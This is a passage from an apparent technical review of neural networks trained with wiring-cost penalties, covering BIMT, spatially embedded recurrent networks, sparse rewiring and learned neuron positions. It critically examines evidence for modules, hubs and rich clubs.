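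The algorithmic tasks gave less predictable results. For addition modulo 59, which works like adding hours on a 59-hour clock, the network formed three parallel modules. It was 100% accurate, but removing one module reduced accuracy to between 15% and 34%, depending on which was removed. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting. If the modules were reliable voters, the network would stay accurate after losing one, so each must be rather unreliable alone. The modules combine their results near the output, without a hub to coordinate them.

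Another task was to combine permutations of four objects. The network kept nine active components in the layer that represents the permutations, the same number as the entries in the 3 × 3 matrices that can represent them mathematically. However, Liu and colleagues report in an appendix that the learned representation is not a linear transformation of those matrices, so the match is partly superficial.

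In the network for recognising handwritten digits, each layer was a flat grid, and the grids were stacked in three dimensions. Accuracy was 98.2% with BIMT and 98.5% without a penalty. The network learned to ignore pixels at the edge of the image, which are always blank. Swapping put the outputs for 1 and 7 next to each other.

The table gives the modularity, Q, of networks trained without a penalty, with L1 and with BIMT, averaged over five runs. The last column gives the share of the total rise in Q that L1 achieved without using distance.

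| Task | No penalty | L1 | BIMT | Share of rise with L1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with independent parts | 0.207 | 0.512 | 0.581 | 82% |
| Formula with shared squares | 0.151 | 0.456 | 0.543 | 78% |
| Distance formula | 0.145 | 0.328 | 0.392 | 74% |
| Two interlocking crescents of points | 0.291 | 0.289 | 0.338 | none |
| Addition modulo 59 | 0.194 | 0.435 | 0.535 | 71% |
| Permutations | 0.129 | 0.371 | 0.634 | 48% |
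| Linear regression by a small transformer | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.161 | none |
| Handwritten digits | 0.073 | 0.099 | 0.238 | 16% |

BIMT produced the highest modularity (Q) on all eight tasks, but on four of them L1 accounted for more than 70% of the rise. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate the effects of sparsity and modularity. BIMT also made the networks less accurate on some tasks. On the distance formula, the error was still small but about ten times as high as without a penalty.

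Individual networks also vary a good deal. In the modular addition task, adding noise with a standard deviation of only 0.000001 to the starting weights noticeably changed the final wiring, although the broad tree-like shape remained.

These layered networks are poor tests of small-worldness or rich clubs because their connections run only between adjacent layers. Two neighbours of a unit can therefore never link to each other, so clustering is zero whatever the penalty. Hubs can link to each other only if they are in adjacent layers. A core of interlinked hubs needs a network with fewer restrictions on which units can connect, such as a recurrent one.

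### Locality imposed by a fixed mask

A penalty on distance encourages local connections, but researchers can also impose them. In *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints*, Khona, Chandra and colleagues (2022) placed the units of a recurrent network on a flat sheet and kept the weights between units more than a distance d apart at zero throughout training.

They first used a set of 20 tasks that is common in neuroscience. The network receives a direction on one or two rings of input units and a signal for which task to perform. After a cue, it has to answer with the right direction, in some tasks from memory. Khona and colleagues found that these tasks are easier than they look. With d = 0, where each unit connects only to itself, the network still learned all 20 tasks, and it learned them faster than a fully connected network.

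A unit with a connection of weight 1 to itself keeps its previous activity and adds each new input to it. This running sum was enough to solve the tasks. When the researchers removed the units with large self-connections, performance fell to chance on every task except two that need no memory. Removing the units with small self-connections did not reduce performance.

The isolated units also fell into 12 clusters when the researchers grouped them by how much each unit's activity varied within each task. This functional modularity can't have come from connections between units, because there were none. It came from the input weights, which were similar for similar tasks. Anatomical modularity, as later work on BIMT uses the term, also requires units with similar functions to connect strongly to one another and lie close together in space.

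Khona and colleagues extended the set to 84 tasks to include ones that require communication between units. Some of the new tasks require the network to shift its answer according to the length of a delay, and others require a moving sequence of directions. Pools of isolated units never exceeded 50% accuracy on this set, however large they were.

After 10,000 training steps, a local network of 2,500 units with d = 10 had an accuracy of about 82%, compared with 71% for a fully connected network of the same size and 73% for the best L1 network. But the mask rules out both hubs and long connections. Each unit can connect to roughly πd² others, or about 314 when d is 10, and only units near the edge of the sheet can connect to noticeably fewer. The weights can still be uneven, but no unit can have far more connections than the average.

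Sparsity probably mattered more than locality, since random networks with the same number of connections did almost as well as local ones. The researchers also tried small-world networks, replacing some local connections with random long ones while keeping the total fixed. The shortcuts gave no advantage, and the purely local network was slightly ahead at the later of two checks during training. Short paths evidently helped little even on the 84 tasks, so training on those tasks would be unlikely to produce a core.

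### Growing Brains

Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, combined BIMT with the same tasks. They placed 400 recurrent units on a 20 × 20 sheet and trained the network on the 20 tasks with the penalty

λ × Σ |w| (1 + A d)

for connections within the sheet. Connections to and from the sheet had an L1 penalty but no length. As in the seRNN, every unit could receive the inputs directly and contribute directly to the output.

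After training, only about 100 units were still important for the tasks, most of them near the middle of the sheet. The functional clusters of these units also formed patches in space. The network had a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than L1 networks did. When the researchers arranged the units along a line instead, the network did not have this advantage on either the 20 tasks or the 84, but the spatial patches still formed in both cases.

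The researchers used two measures to test whether the patches could have arisen by chance: the fraction of isolated units, meaning those with no member of their own functional cluster among their eight neighbours on the grid, and how widely the members of a cluster were spread across the grid. They shuffled the positions of the important units 10,000 times and calculated both measures for each arrangement. The BIMT network had clearly lower values than the shuffled arrangements. The values for networks trained with L1 or with no penalty were well within the shuffled range.

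The L1 networks could pass this test only by chance, because of permutation symmetry. If two hidden units exchange places and keep their weights, neither the task error nor the L1 penalty changes. The starting weights are random and do not favour any position. Training is therefore equally likely to produce any arrangement of the same units, so the actual arrangement is equivalent to a random shuffle. The distance term breaks this symmetry because it penalises some arrangements more than others.

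As with the L1 networks in the seRNN study, this does not rule out modules, since strongly linked units may be scattered across the sheet. *KAN 2.0* (2024) provides an example, applying BIMT's swaps to networks after training, including ordinary layered ones. On a task made of five independent parts, swapping alone made an ordinary network's modules visible. On a task with nested majority votes, the overall structure remained unclear even after swapping.

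Both tests in *Growing Brains* thus concern where functions are located in the network, not its topology. A network could pass them with or without hubs. The study does not report degrees, participation or a rich-club coefficient.

### The second peak at distance 0.6

In *Growing Brains*, connections became weaker with distance, as the penalty would suggest, but there was a second peak of fairly strong connections at a distance of around 0.6 of the sheet's width, or about 12 grid steps. This peak might seem to be evidence of connector hubs. Liu, Khona and colleagues write that it is "probably attributed to inter-module connections".

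The penalty on such connections was mild, which makes them less surprising. With A = 1, the penalty is 1.6 times the weight for a connection of length 0.6 and 1.05 times the weight for one between neighbouring units. The long connection's penalty is therefore only about one and a half times that of a short one of the same weight, and a modest benefit to the task could be enough to preserve it.

The geometry of the sheet may also contribute to the peak. The study measures distance by adding horizontal and vertical steps, and on a full square sheet, more pairs of units are about 0.59 apart than any other distance. Strong connections placed at random would therefore have this length most often. The surviving units were concentrated near the middle, where typical distances are shorter, so this is probably not the whole explanation. Dividing the number of strong connections at each distance by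 the number of surviving pairs at that distance would show whether geometry accounts for the peak.

Even if the peak does consist of links between modules, it does not show which units those links connect. Suppose 100 units form five clusters of 20, each unit has ten links within its cluster, and 40 links of length 0.6 run between clusters. If those 40 links connect 80 different units, each of the 80 has 11 links and a participation coefficient of 0.17, and there are no hubs. If they instead connect just ten units, two in each cluster, each of the ten can link to all eight in the other clusters. Each then has 18 links and a participation coefficient of 0.64, and the ten would form a small connective core, with at least 40 of the 45 possible links among them present. A plot of weight against distance would look the same for both networks.

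The trained weights of the *Growing Brains* network would be enough to distinguish these cases. The first step would be to find modules from the connections, since shared inputs can produce clusters in activity. The next would be to calculate each unit's degree and participation over a range of thresholds, and then the rich-club coefficient. As with an seRNN, the shuffled comparison networks should preserve connection lengths as well as degrees. Because recurrent connections have a direction, incoming and outgoing links need separate counts to distinguish units that broadcast to several modules from those that collect signals from them but send few back. Finally, silencing the candidate hubs would show whether the modules still influence one another without them.

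### Later uses and criticisms

Most later work on BIMT has been about interpretability. In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested whether BIMT helps an algorithm find circuits, the small parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. The networks classified handwritten digits, and the algorithm looked for circuits that detect circles or straight lines.

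Nainani's figures only partly support the conclusion that BIMT makes the search significantly better and faster. For circles, the circuit's output differed from the full network's by 1.27 with BIMT, 2.34 with L1 and 8.94 with no penalty. For straight lines, the difference was 1.33 with BIMT and 1.38 with L1, a gap well within the margin of error. BIMT shortened the search by only about 2% compared with an unpenalized network, while training with swaps needed almost 1.5 times as much memory. As with Q, sparsity alone brought most of the benefit. Nainani also warns that sparse training may force single units to respond to several unrelated features, which would make the circuits harder to interpret.

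*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, by Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), gives better evidence that the modules have distinct functions. They trained small layered networks to move an agent around a grid, using a distance penalty and swaps. Separate modules formed for movement along each axis. Disabling a module reduced forward and backward moves by 83% in one network and up and down moves by 95% in another.

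When modules first appeared, the agent's success rate had dropped by 11% to 13% in two tasks with moving obstacles, but by less than 1% in a task where it had to reach the correct one of two keys. Soligo and colleagues also criticise the standard algorithms for finding modules, which maximise Q. These algorithms assume that any two units could connect, which is not true in a layered network, and they tend to split modules between layers. This is also a reason for caution about the Q values in *Seeing Is Believing*, although comparing networks with the same layers is safer than relying on the absolute values.

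The same researchers tested the distance penalty and neuron swapping separately. Both made modules more isolated, but only the distance penalty made the modules in the wiring match those in the activity more closely.

As Soligo and colleagues increased the penalty, the modules in the obstacle tasks eventually became completely independent. In the key task, both movement modules kept using the identity of the target key, because the agent could not succeed without it. They received it directly from the input, so no hub had to pass it on. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Salatiello (2026), credits a bias towards short connections with several benefits of modularity, including dividing tasks into subtasks and forgetting less of old tasks. Salatiello mentions tightly linked connector hubs when describing natural networks, but researchers experimenting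 with BIMT have not yet looked for them in artificial ones.

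## Wiring cost with a fixed number of connections

Comparisons with L1 networks help separate the effect of distance from that of sparsity, but an L1 network usually ends up with a different number of connections than a network trained with a wiring cost. In *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, Zhang, Moore and colleagues (2025) kept the number fixed throughout training by replacing each weak connection that disappeared with a new one. A network can then save wire by exchanging long connections for short ones, but not by having fewer connections.

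The number of connections matters because sparsity alone changes the measures of structure. Even in random networks, the best division into modules has a higher modularity (Q) when there are fewer links. In *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), pruned layered networks were often easier to divide into clusters than all 320 of their shuffled versions, even though their units had no positions. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), a plain L1 penalty raised clustering more than a distance cost did.

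### The loss and the rewiring methods

The loss is the task error plus the wiring cost multiplied by η, the strength of the penalty. The wiring cost has no communicability factor and covers only the connections that currently exist. The penalty pushes each weight towards zero with a force proportional to the connection's length, so a connection twice as long needs twice the opposing gradient from the task error to keep its weight. Long connections that are not needed for the task become weak, and the rewiring method then removes them.

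Zhang and colleagues used three existing methods. Sparse evolutionary training (SET) removes a fixed fraction of the weakest connections after each pass through the training data and adds the same number of new ones with a weight of zero. Deep rewiring (DeepR) gives each connection a fixed sign and adds random noise to the weights during training. If a weight would change sign, DeepR replaces that connection with another whose weight is almost zero. Dynamic sparse reparameterization (DSR) removes weights below a threshold, which it doubles or halves to keep the number of removals close to a target.

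Researchers often use such methods without distances, as in *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* (2026). Zhang and colleagues, however, made the chance of a new connection inversely proportional to its length, so distance affects the network through both the penalty and the choice of new connections. On a circle of 131 evenly spaced units, for example, a unit's 20 nearest neighbours are 15% of its possible partners but would receive about 59% of its new connections.

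Even when the number of connections is fixed, the wiring cost reduces their total weight, much as L1 does. The researchers therefore also compared the wiring cost with L1 and with L2, a penalty on squared weights. DeepR already includes part of this control, because its update rule has an L1 term with or without a wiring cost.

### Four kinds of network on a circle

Each network had 131 recurrent units at random positions on a circle, with fewer than 10% of the possible connections between them. The researchers trained simple recurrent networks, gated recurrent units (GRUs), which learn how much of their earlier activity to keep, and two kinds of network whose activity changes continuously in time.

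The networks had three tasks. The first was to recognise handwritten digits presented row by row. The second was to divide recordings of hand gestures into five phases, such as preparation and rest. The third, human activity recognition, was to sort readings from body-worn sensors into seven categories, such as walking, sitting and falling.

The circle is useful for studying hubs because no point on it is more central than another. Position might explain a hub on the seRNN's grid, but it would not explain one on the circle unless units happened to crowd together. However, as in the seRNN, every unit receives the input directly and contributes directly to the output, so the tasks create little need for hubs.

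### Accuracy, modularity and clustering

Networks with the wiring cost were generally more accurate than those without it, across all four kinds of network, three datasets and three rewiring methods. The paper shows these gains in box plots but gives no average. Some gain is to be expected if the researchers tuned η for each task, because the baseline is the case where η is zero.

They then varied η from 0.00001 to 0.01 in GRUs trained on human activity recognition, with ten runs at each setting. As η increased, accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell. Modularity and clustering rose considerably, peaked near the range where accuracy was best, and then fell. The pattern was similar with all three rewiring methods.

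This is better evidence for an effect of distance than the earlier comparisons with L1, because the rise in Q cannot come from a loss of connections. The preference for short new connections is also unlikely to explain the rise, since it does not depend on η. A small source of bias remains because Zhang and colleagues ignored direction when they measured Q and clustering. Two units that connect in both directions count as having one link, so a network with 1,500 connections could have between 750 and 1,500 links. A preference for short connections makes two-way pairs more common, so the penalised networks may have been slightly sparser by this count.

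The fall at high η probably happens because the penalty pushes nearly all weights towards zero, so chance has more influence on which connections survive and the wiring becomes less organised. The fall may depend on the method, however. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, modularity kept rising with the distance cost up to the strongest penalty.

Zhang and colleagues report that the wiring cost can also improve accuracy compared with L1 and L2. They suggest that geometry leaves training with fewer arrangements to search. Another possible reason is that distance breaks the permutation symmetry between units. Shuffling the table of distances would help test whether geometry matters, because each pair of units would keep a fixed length but the lengths would no longer correspond to any layout in space. If accuracy still improved, the gain would come from penalising connections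 unequally rather than from geometry. Modules should mostly disappear in such a network, because two units assigned short distances to a third would no longer tend to have a short distance between them.

Short wiring does not improve accuracy in every network. Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, built a network from the complete wiring map of a fruit fly's brain and trained only the strengths of the existing connections. The network told circles from stars with 64% accuracy. When the researchers rewired it without regard to distance, accuracy rose to 70%, but the wiring cost was much higher. A version with long connections but the same total wiring cost also did better than the fly's wiring. The fly's wiring outperformed only the versions that also kept its distribution of connection lengths.

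These results come from a single rewired network of each type, but the difference from Zhang and colleagues' results makes sense. In the fly model, a signal has only three steps to get from the eye to the cells that determine the answer, and long connections help it reach more of the brain in those steps. In the networks on a circle, the input is present throughout the network from the start.

### Removing one module at a time

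To find out whether the modules had different functions, Zhang and colleagues deleted them one at a time from GRUs trained on human activity recognition and measured accuracy on each category without retraining. One GRU trained with the wiring cost had four clear modules. Deleting any of the first three nearly abolished its ability to recognise several activities, including walking. Falling was an exception, at least for two of these modules: deleting either did no harm and could even improve accuracy. (The paper also lists falling among the activities that suffered, which is inconsistent.)

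This is specialisation of a limited kind, since recognising walking depended on at least three of the four modules. The researchers summarised the pattern with two measures. If acc(i, m) is the relative change in accuracy on subtask i after the deletion of module m, then

task variance of module m = variance of acc(i, m) across subtasks

module variance of subtask i = variance of acc(i, m) across modules

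Task variance is high if a module matters much more for some subtasks than for others. Module variance is high if a subtask depends much more on some modules than on others. The table shows three invented cases with two modules, A and B, and two subtasks.

| Case | Change on subtasks 1 and 2 without A | Change on subtasks 1 and 2 without B | Average task variance | Average module variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
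| Each module serves one subtask | −80%, 0% | 0%, −80% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| A serves both and B neither | −80%, −80% | 0%, 0% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Both modules serve both subtasks | −40%, −40% | −40%, −40% | 0 | 0 |

Both averages were higher with the wiring cost under all three rewiring methods. All six differences were significant at the 5% level, and three at the 0.1% level.

Module size could explain part of the increase. Networks without the wiring cost divided into a larger number of indistinct modules, so each deletion removed fewer units and probably did less damage. Halving every change in accuracy would cut both variances to a quarter, even if the modules were just as specialised. Deleting random groups of units of the same sizes would show how much of the difference module size explains.

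The network also has to choose one category each time, which complicates the result for falling. A damaged network may start to choose one category too often. If it labelled more inputs "falling" than before, it would recognise more of the real falls and miss more examples of the other categories, even if no module had specialised in falling. Counting the false alarms in each category would show whether this had happened.

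### Neuron positions from a worm and a sea squirt

Zhang and colleagues also placed units at the positions of real neurons in two small animals, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* (279 neurons and 2,194 connections) and the larva of the sea squirt *Ciona intestinalis* (177 neurons and 1,920 connections). Each GRU had as many units and connections as the animal, but training determined which units the connections joined. The task was again human activity recognition, with DeepR as the rewiring method.

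The researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K–S) distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the connection lengths in the trained networks with those in the animals. For example, if 70% of an animal's connections are shorter than a given length but only 50% of the network's are, the K–S distance is at least 0.2.

With a weak penalty, the networks' connection lengths clearly differed from the animal's. As η increased, the K–S distance fell while accuracy remained stable. With a still stronger penalty, the match worsened and accuracy declined. At intermediate penalties, the networks were therefore both accurate and similar to the animals in their connection lengths.

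### What the match in lengths proves

The researchers tried many values of η, rather than predicting the right one in advance, and found a range where the lengths matched. A strong penalty makes connections shorter than an animal's, since real nervous systems do not minimise wire. *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections* shows that rearranging the worm's neurons could substantially reduce its total wiring. If a weak penalty leaves connections too long, some value in between will give about the right average length, so some match was likely.

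Matching the shape of the distribution is harder than matching its average, but the rule for new connections may have helped. *Geometric Scaling Law in Real Neuronal Networks* (Zhang, Moore and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, reports that the chance of a connection in fruit flies falls with distance as a power law with an exponent between −0.70 and −0.85. The rule for new connections uses a fairly close exponent of −1. If worms and sea squirts are similar to flies, the rule favours realistic lengths even without the penalty. The rule can't fully explain the match, however, because the match was poor when the penalty was weak.

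The researchers compared each trained network with a version that kept the same connections but shuffled the positions of the units. Almost any preference for short connections would do better than this baseline. A more demanding test would choose η using the sea squirt and then check whether the same value works for the worm. It would also help to train networks on shuffled answers, as Achterberg and colleagues did with seRNNs. Recognising human activities has little to do with what a worm's nervous system does, so if the connection lengths still matched, the match would reflect the penalty and the layout rather than the demands of a task.

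The finding that the match coincides with high accuracy is somewhat more informative, because the two could have occurred at different penalties. But accuracy was stable over a range of penalties, which made an overlap more likely.

Even a perfect match in connection lengths would not show that the same neurons connect to each other. In *Coming up short*, Oldham, Fornito and Ball (2025) tuned ten generative models of the human brain to minimise the largest of four K–S distances, including the one for connection length. On average, the models reproduced only 28% to 44% of the brain's connections, and at most 9% of those longer than 90 mm. They also put hubs in the wrong places, as had the 13 models fitted by Arnatkeviciute and colleagues.

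Long connections were especially important for the location of hubs. When Oldham and colleagues kept only the brain's connections shorter than 30 mm, the number of connections each region had correlated only weakly with its original number (r = 0.23). A network can therefore have a realistic proportion of long connections without realistic hubs.

### The worm's hubs

The nervous system of *C. elegans* has a rich club. *Hub connectivity, neuronal diversity, and gene expression in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* (Arnatkevic̆iūtė, Fulcher and colleagues, 2018) defined a hub as a neuron with more than 44 connections, about twice the average of 21. Most of the hubs were command interneurons, which control the worm's movement. According to *Rich-club in the brain's macrostructure*, an earlier analysis found a rich club of 11 neurons, whose connections made up 48% of the total connection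 distance and 52% of the connections between modules.

A trained network could match the worm's connection lengths without having any hubs, and wiring cost alone probably would not produce them. When *Trade-off between Multiple Constraints Enables Simultaneous Formation of Modules and Hubs* reconstructed real networks under that constraint alone, the results had only short connections and no hubs. Zhang and colleagues did not test for a rich club, and they list connector hubs as a topic for future work.

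Their *C. elegans* network would be a good place to look for hubs. Unlike the networks on a circle, it receives input only through the units at the positions of 86 sensory neurons and produces output only through those at the positions of motor neurons. Signals have to travel between the two groups, as they did in the network where Beyh and colleagues found a rich club. The fixed number of connections would make hubs easier to interpret, because one unit can gain connections only if others lose them. Each unit corresponds to a known neuron, so researchers could check whether training gives the most connections to the units at the positions of the worm's command interneurons.

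## Changes of neuron type, network size and unit position

The seRNNs of 2023 all had 100 units of one simple type, fixed to the points of one grid. Later studies tried units that communicate in spikes, networks of different sizes, and units that move during training. These studies also help to separate factors that the original design combined. They help distinguish the effect of distance from that of communicability, and the effect of giving units a position from that of a penalty on distance.

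### Spiking units

In an ordinary recurrent network, a unit's activity is a number that it passes on at every time step, much like a neuron's average firing rate. Sheeran and colleagues compared such rate networks with networks of spiking units. A spiking unit has a voltage that rises with its input and gradually leaks away. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the unit sends a brief pulse and the voltage drops. Training could adjust both the weights and how fast each unit's voltage leaks.

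Both kinds of network had 100 units on the 5 × 5 × 4 grid. For each penalty, the researchers trained 1,000 rate networks and 100 spiking networks over a range of penalty strengths. The rate networks performed the one-choice inference task from the 2023 study. The spiking networks identified spoken digits in English and German from recordings that a model of the inner ear had converted into spikes. Chance accuracy was 5% for the 20 categories, and the analysis included spiking networks with accuracy above 45%.

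The spiking seRNNs became more modular than spiking L1 networks, as the rate networks had. Sheeran and colleagues infer that the modularity comes from the penalty and not from the type of unit or the task. The result holds for two quite different combinations of unit and task, but both changed together, so the design can't show how much either matters. In the spoken-digit networks, every unit could still receive the input directly and contribute directly to the output, which makes hubs less useful.

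### Weight entropy

Many different networks can have the same modularity. To describe them further, Sheeran and colleagues measured how evenly the weight is spread over the connections. If pᵢⱼ is a connection's share of the total absolute weight, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ

They also divide by the number of units, which makes no difference when all networks are the same size. If 100 connections have equal weights, H is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. If ten of them carry half the weight and the other 90 share the rest, H is 5.9 bits, the same as for 60 equal connections.

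The seRNNs ended training with lower entropy than the L1 networks, whether or not the units were spiking. The researchers conclude, mainly from this measure, that seRNNs can take far fewer modular arrangements than L1 networks.

Entropy alone does not establish that, because it depends on the sizes of the weights and not on where they are. Moving all the weights to randomly chosen pairs of units would leave H unchanged, and a few strong connections can be placed among 10,000 possible ones in a vast number of ways. Strong connections in seRNNs tend to be short, which limits where they can go and is better evidence for a narrow range. A more direct test would be to compare pairs of trained networks and count how often they connect the same positions.

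### Distance and communicability separately

Sheeran and colleagues also trained networks with each factor of the seRNN penalty on its own. One group had only the wiring cost, and another had a penalty on weight times communicability, Σ |wᵢⱼ| Cᵢⱼ. Together with the L1 networks and the seRNNs, these made four groups.

The distance-only networks had the lowest entropy of the four groups. Distance alone is enough to concentrate the weights, and adding communicability seems to reduce that concentration slightly. This is probably because C is high for a link that carries a large share of the strength of both its units, as in the isolated pair described earlier, so the factor penalizes concentrating most of a unit's weight on one partner.

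A distance penalty also seems to be enough to produce modularity, which is different from low entropy. BIMT has no communicability factor, yet it produced higher modularity than L1 on all eight tasks in *Seeing Is Believing*.

The effect of communicability alone is harder to interpret because units connect to themselves. The exponential that defines communicability, C, begins with the identity matrix, which adds 1 to each unit's communicability with itself. In a network of 100 units with equal weights between all of them, C is about 1.02 between a unit and itself and 0.017 between two different units. A penalty on weight times communicability would then be about 59 times as heavy on self-connections as on other connections of the same weight. Shakiba and colleagues avoided this in their later version by setting each unit's communicability with itself to zero.

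The seRNNs also had low entropy in the communicability matrix itself, so a few pairs of units communicated much better than the rest. This could come from a core through which most signals pass, but it could equally come from many separate pairs of strongly linked units, with high communicability within each pair and none with the rest of the network.

Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, penalised communication without using unit positions. They added up all routes of up to ten steps from the inputs to the outputs, with longer routes counting for less, and penalised the total. Their networks had only 16 recurrent units. Compared with L1 networks, these networks had larger weights but weaker total routes, and the best of them made smaller errors on both tasks tested. Because the measure uses signed weights,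 a positive route and a negative one can cancel out, which cannot happen in the seRNN penalty.

One of these tasks was to average noisy inputs that came in four groups. In networks trained with L1, the map of routes from inputs to outputs matched the ideal solution almost perfectly (r = 0.99), but the recurrent weights matched it poorly (r = 0.24). Sharma and colleagues conclude that the weights alone do not reveal the structure of the solution. However, the recurrent units could still have formed modules. Their order is arbitrary, so four clear modules could be scattered through the table of weights and correlate poorly with the ideal pattern. Calculating Q would avoid this problem because Q does not depend on the order of the units.

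### Connections from a unit to itself

A distance penalty, by contrast, does not apply to self-connections, so weight may build up on them as the penalty gets stronger. Self-connections can also be useful, as the isolated units were in Khona and colleagues' experiments.

This might explain part of the difference between seRNNs and L1 networks. If all the weight were spread evenly over 100 self-connections, H would be 6.6 bits, compared with 13.3 bits if it were spread evenly over all 10,000 connections. Self-connections would also affect modularity, because they always lie inside a module. In a network where each unit connects only to itself, every unit is its own module and Q is 0.99, even though no units interact. Sheeran and colleagues do not say whether they removed self-connections before calculating Q.

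They also found a change in the networks' eigenvalues, which may have the same cause. In a simple linear network, each eigenvalue gives the factor by which one pattern of activity grows or shrinks at each step. Patterns with complex eigenvalues also oscillate. As the penalty increased, the eigenvalues of seRNNs moved onto the real line and spread out along it, while the largest stayed somewhat smaller than in L1 networks. The researchers suggest that this gives the network a wider range of timescales.

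Their explanation is that the distance from i to j equals the distance from j to i, so the weights become symmetric, and symmetric matrices have only real eigenvalues. But equal distances do not require equal weights. If one unit excites its neighbour with a weight of 1 and the neighbour inhibits it with a weight of −1, the two connections have the same penalty, but the activity oscillates. A simpler possibility is that self-connections dominate, so the eigenvalues are close to the self-connection weights, which are real. Repeating the analysis without self-connections would show how much of the result depends on them.

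### Networks of 50, 100 and 200 units

In *Paying the Price for Reach* (2025), Aslan and Nitschke trained networks of 50, 100 and 200 units with the full seRNN penalty. They varied its strength, λ, from 0.01 to 0.25 and trained 20 networks for each combination of size and strength. The task was a simple form of foraging. The network receives one of four seasons for 20 steps, waits 10 steps, and then receives one of six food colours for 20 steps. It must decide whether to eat. Yellow food is always safe, black never is, and each other colour is safe in only one season.

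Networks of all three sizes reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy with weak to moderate penalties. With stronger penalties, accuracy fell most sharply in the 200-unit networks, to an average of 88.3% at λ = 0.16, while the 50-unit networks stayed above 90% throughout. Aslan and Nitschke suggest that larger networks depend more on particular long connections and perform worse when the penalty weakens those connections.

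These accuracies are less impressive than they look. If all 24 combinations of season and food are equally common, a network that ignores the season and eats only yellow food is right in 20 of them, or 83% of the time. An average of 88.3% is therefore only about 30% of the way from this rule's accuracy to a perfect score. Some of the 20 networks may have learned the task fully while others ignored the season.

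The evidence that larger networks are more sensitive is also weak. The differences between sizes were not statistically significant at any penalty strength, and at λ = 0.25 the largest networks were the most accurate, at 91.3%. The best penalty strength did not fall steadily with network size, although Aslan and Nitschke conclude that it falls as networks grow. Accuracy peaked at λ = 0.03 for 50 units, 0.05 for 100 and 0.01 for 200.

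The effect of a given λ also depends on network size. Before training, when every unit connects to every other with weights of similar size, C is about 1.7 divided by the number of units, or 0.034 for 50 units and 0.0086 for 200. If the grid spacing is the same in both networks, typical distances are about 1.6 times as long in the larger one. A connection of typical length and the same weight would then start with a penalty about 40% as large in the 200-unit network as in the 50-unit one. The relative penalty changes as the weights change, so a fair comparison of sizes would have to match the networks on something other than λ, such as their total wiring cost after training.

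Aslan and Nitschke identify λ between 0.05 and 0.10 as the favourable range, where the networks were clearly modular and small-world but still accurate. In the two larger sizes, Q rose with λ, reaching about 0.15 to 0.18. In the 50-unit networks, it started at about 0.26, fell and then rose again. Part of the difference may be due to chance, since the best division of a random network has a higher Q in small networks than in larger ones of the same density. σ was above 1 in all the networks and generally rose with λ.

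The study had no L1 networks for comparison. The total weight fell steeply as λ increased, so sparsity could account for some of the rise in Q and σ. The comparisons in earlier sections suggest that distance contributes too, but this experiment does not show how much.

The typical length of connections fell steadily as λ increased, but a few long ones usually survived even the strongest penalty. Aslan and Nitschke compare them to the long fibre tracts of the primate brain and suggest that they are critical to the task. They may be, but the communicability factor could also protect a long connection if its units have many other strong links. Comparing the effect of deleting the long connections with that of deleting an equal number of short ones with similar weights would show whether the network depends on the long ones. It would also be useful to know whether the long connections meet at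 a few units, which would suggest hubs, or are spread over many.

Networks with weak penalties learned faster than those with strong ones. But in the networks of Beyh and colleagues, where only some units receive input or produce output, the spatial term sped up learning. Performance became stable after an average of 11,729 training epochs with the term and 21,150 without it. Their spatial term is not a wiring cost, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

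### From 200 units to large models

Networks of 50 to 200 units, only a fourfold range, give little evidence of how a wiring cost would affect a large model. On these grids, the longest distance between two units is 5.2 steps with 50 units and 8.7 with 200. In a cube of a million units, it would be about 171 steps. Long connections would then be penalised far more relative to short ones, and the network might develop a quite different structure.

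The task also stayed the same. Fifty units were enough to learn it, so the larger networks had more units than they needed. Larger brains usually have more specialised regions that may need to work together. Testing how size affects a core would require a more demanding task for the larger networks, for example one with more senses or kinds of decision to combine in changing ways.

The absence of a core in a network of 100 or 200 units may be only weak evidence against one in a much larger network. Shanahan's argument that a core saves wire applies only when many groups must be able to influence one another. Linking four modules directly to one another takes six connections, and linking each to a shared hub takes four, so a hub saves almost nothing, particularly if it has to be an extra unit.

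### Units that learn their positions

So far, distance has only increased a penalty. In a brain, distance also delays signals, and these delays can be useful. Barn owls, for example, use precisely tuned delays to help them locate sounds. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, the delay between two spiking units equals the distance between them, and training moves the units to improve the timing.

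To move a unit i, the method first works out how the loss would change if each delay to or from the unit became slightly longer. It then combines these effects:

∂loss/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂loss/∂dᵢⱼ + ∂loss/∂dⱼᵢ) × (xᵢ − xⱼ) / dᵢⱼ

The last factor gives the direction of each other unit along the x axis. Unit j pulls unit i towards it if shorter delays between them would reduce the loss, and pushes it away if longer delays would. Unit i moves according to the sum of these pulls and pushes, and the same rule applies to its other coordinate.

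Most of the experiments used 128 recurrent units on a plane and the same spoken-digit task as the spiking seRNNs. Training each delay separately would take 128 × 128 = 16,384 values, while the positions take only 256. Computing the delays from positions also restricts them. The delay between two units is the same in both directions, and a direct connection is always at least as fast as a detour through a third unit. A hub therefore can't carry a signal between two units faster than a direct connection would, so any advantage it has must come from something else, such as saving wire.

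Networks with learned positions were about as accurate as networks with separately learned delays and networks with a single delay for all of a unit's outgoing connections. These single delays did not correspond to any layout in space. The task benefits from delays, but the accuracy results do not show that it benefits from basing them on spatial positions.

*Spatial Spiking Neural Networks Enable Efficient and Robust Temporal Computation* (2025) also moves units during training, and the distances between them set the delays. One version lets each delay differ by a limited amount from the value set by the straight-line distance, much as a nerve fibre may take a more or less winding route.

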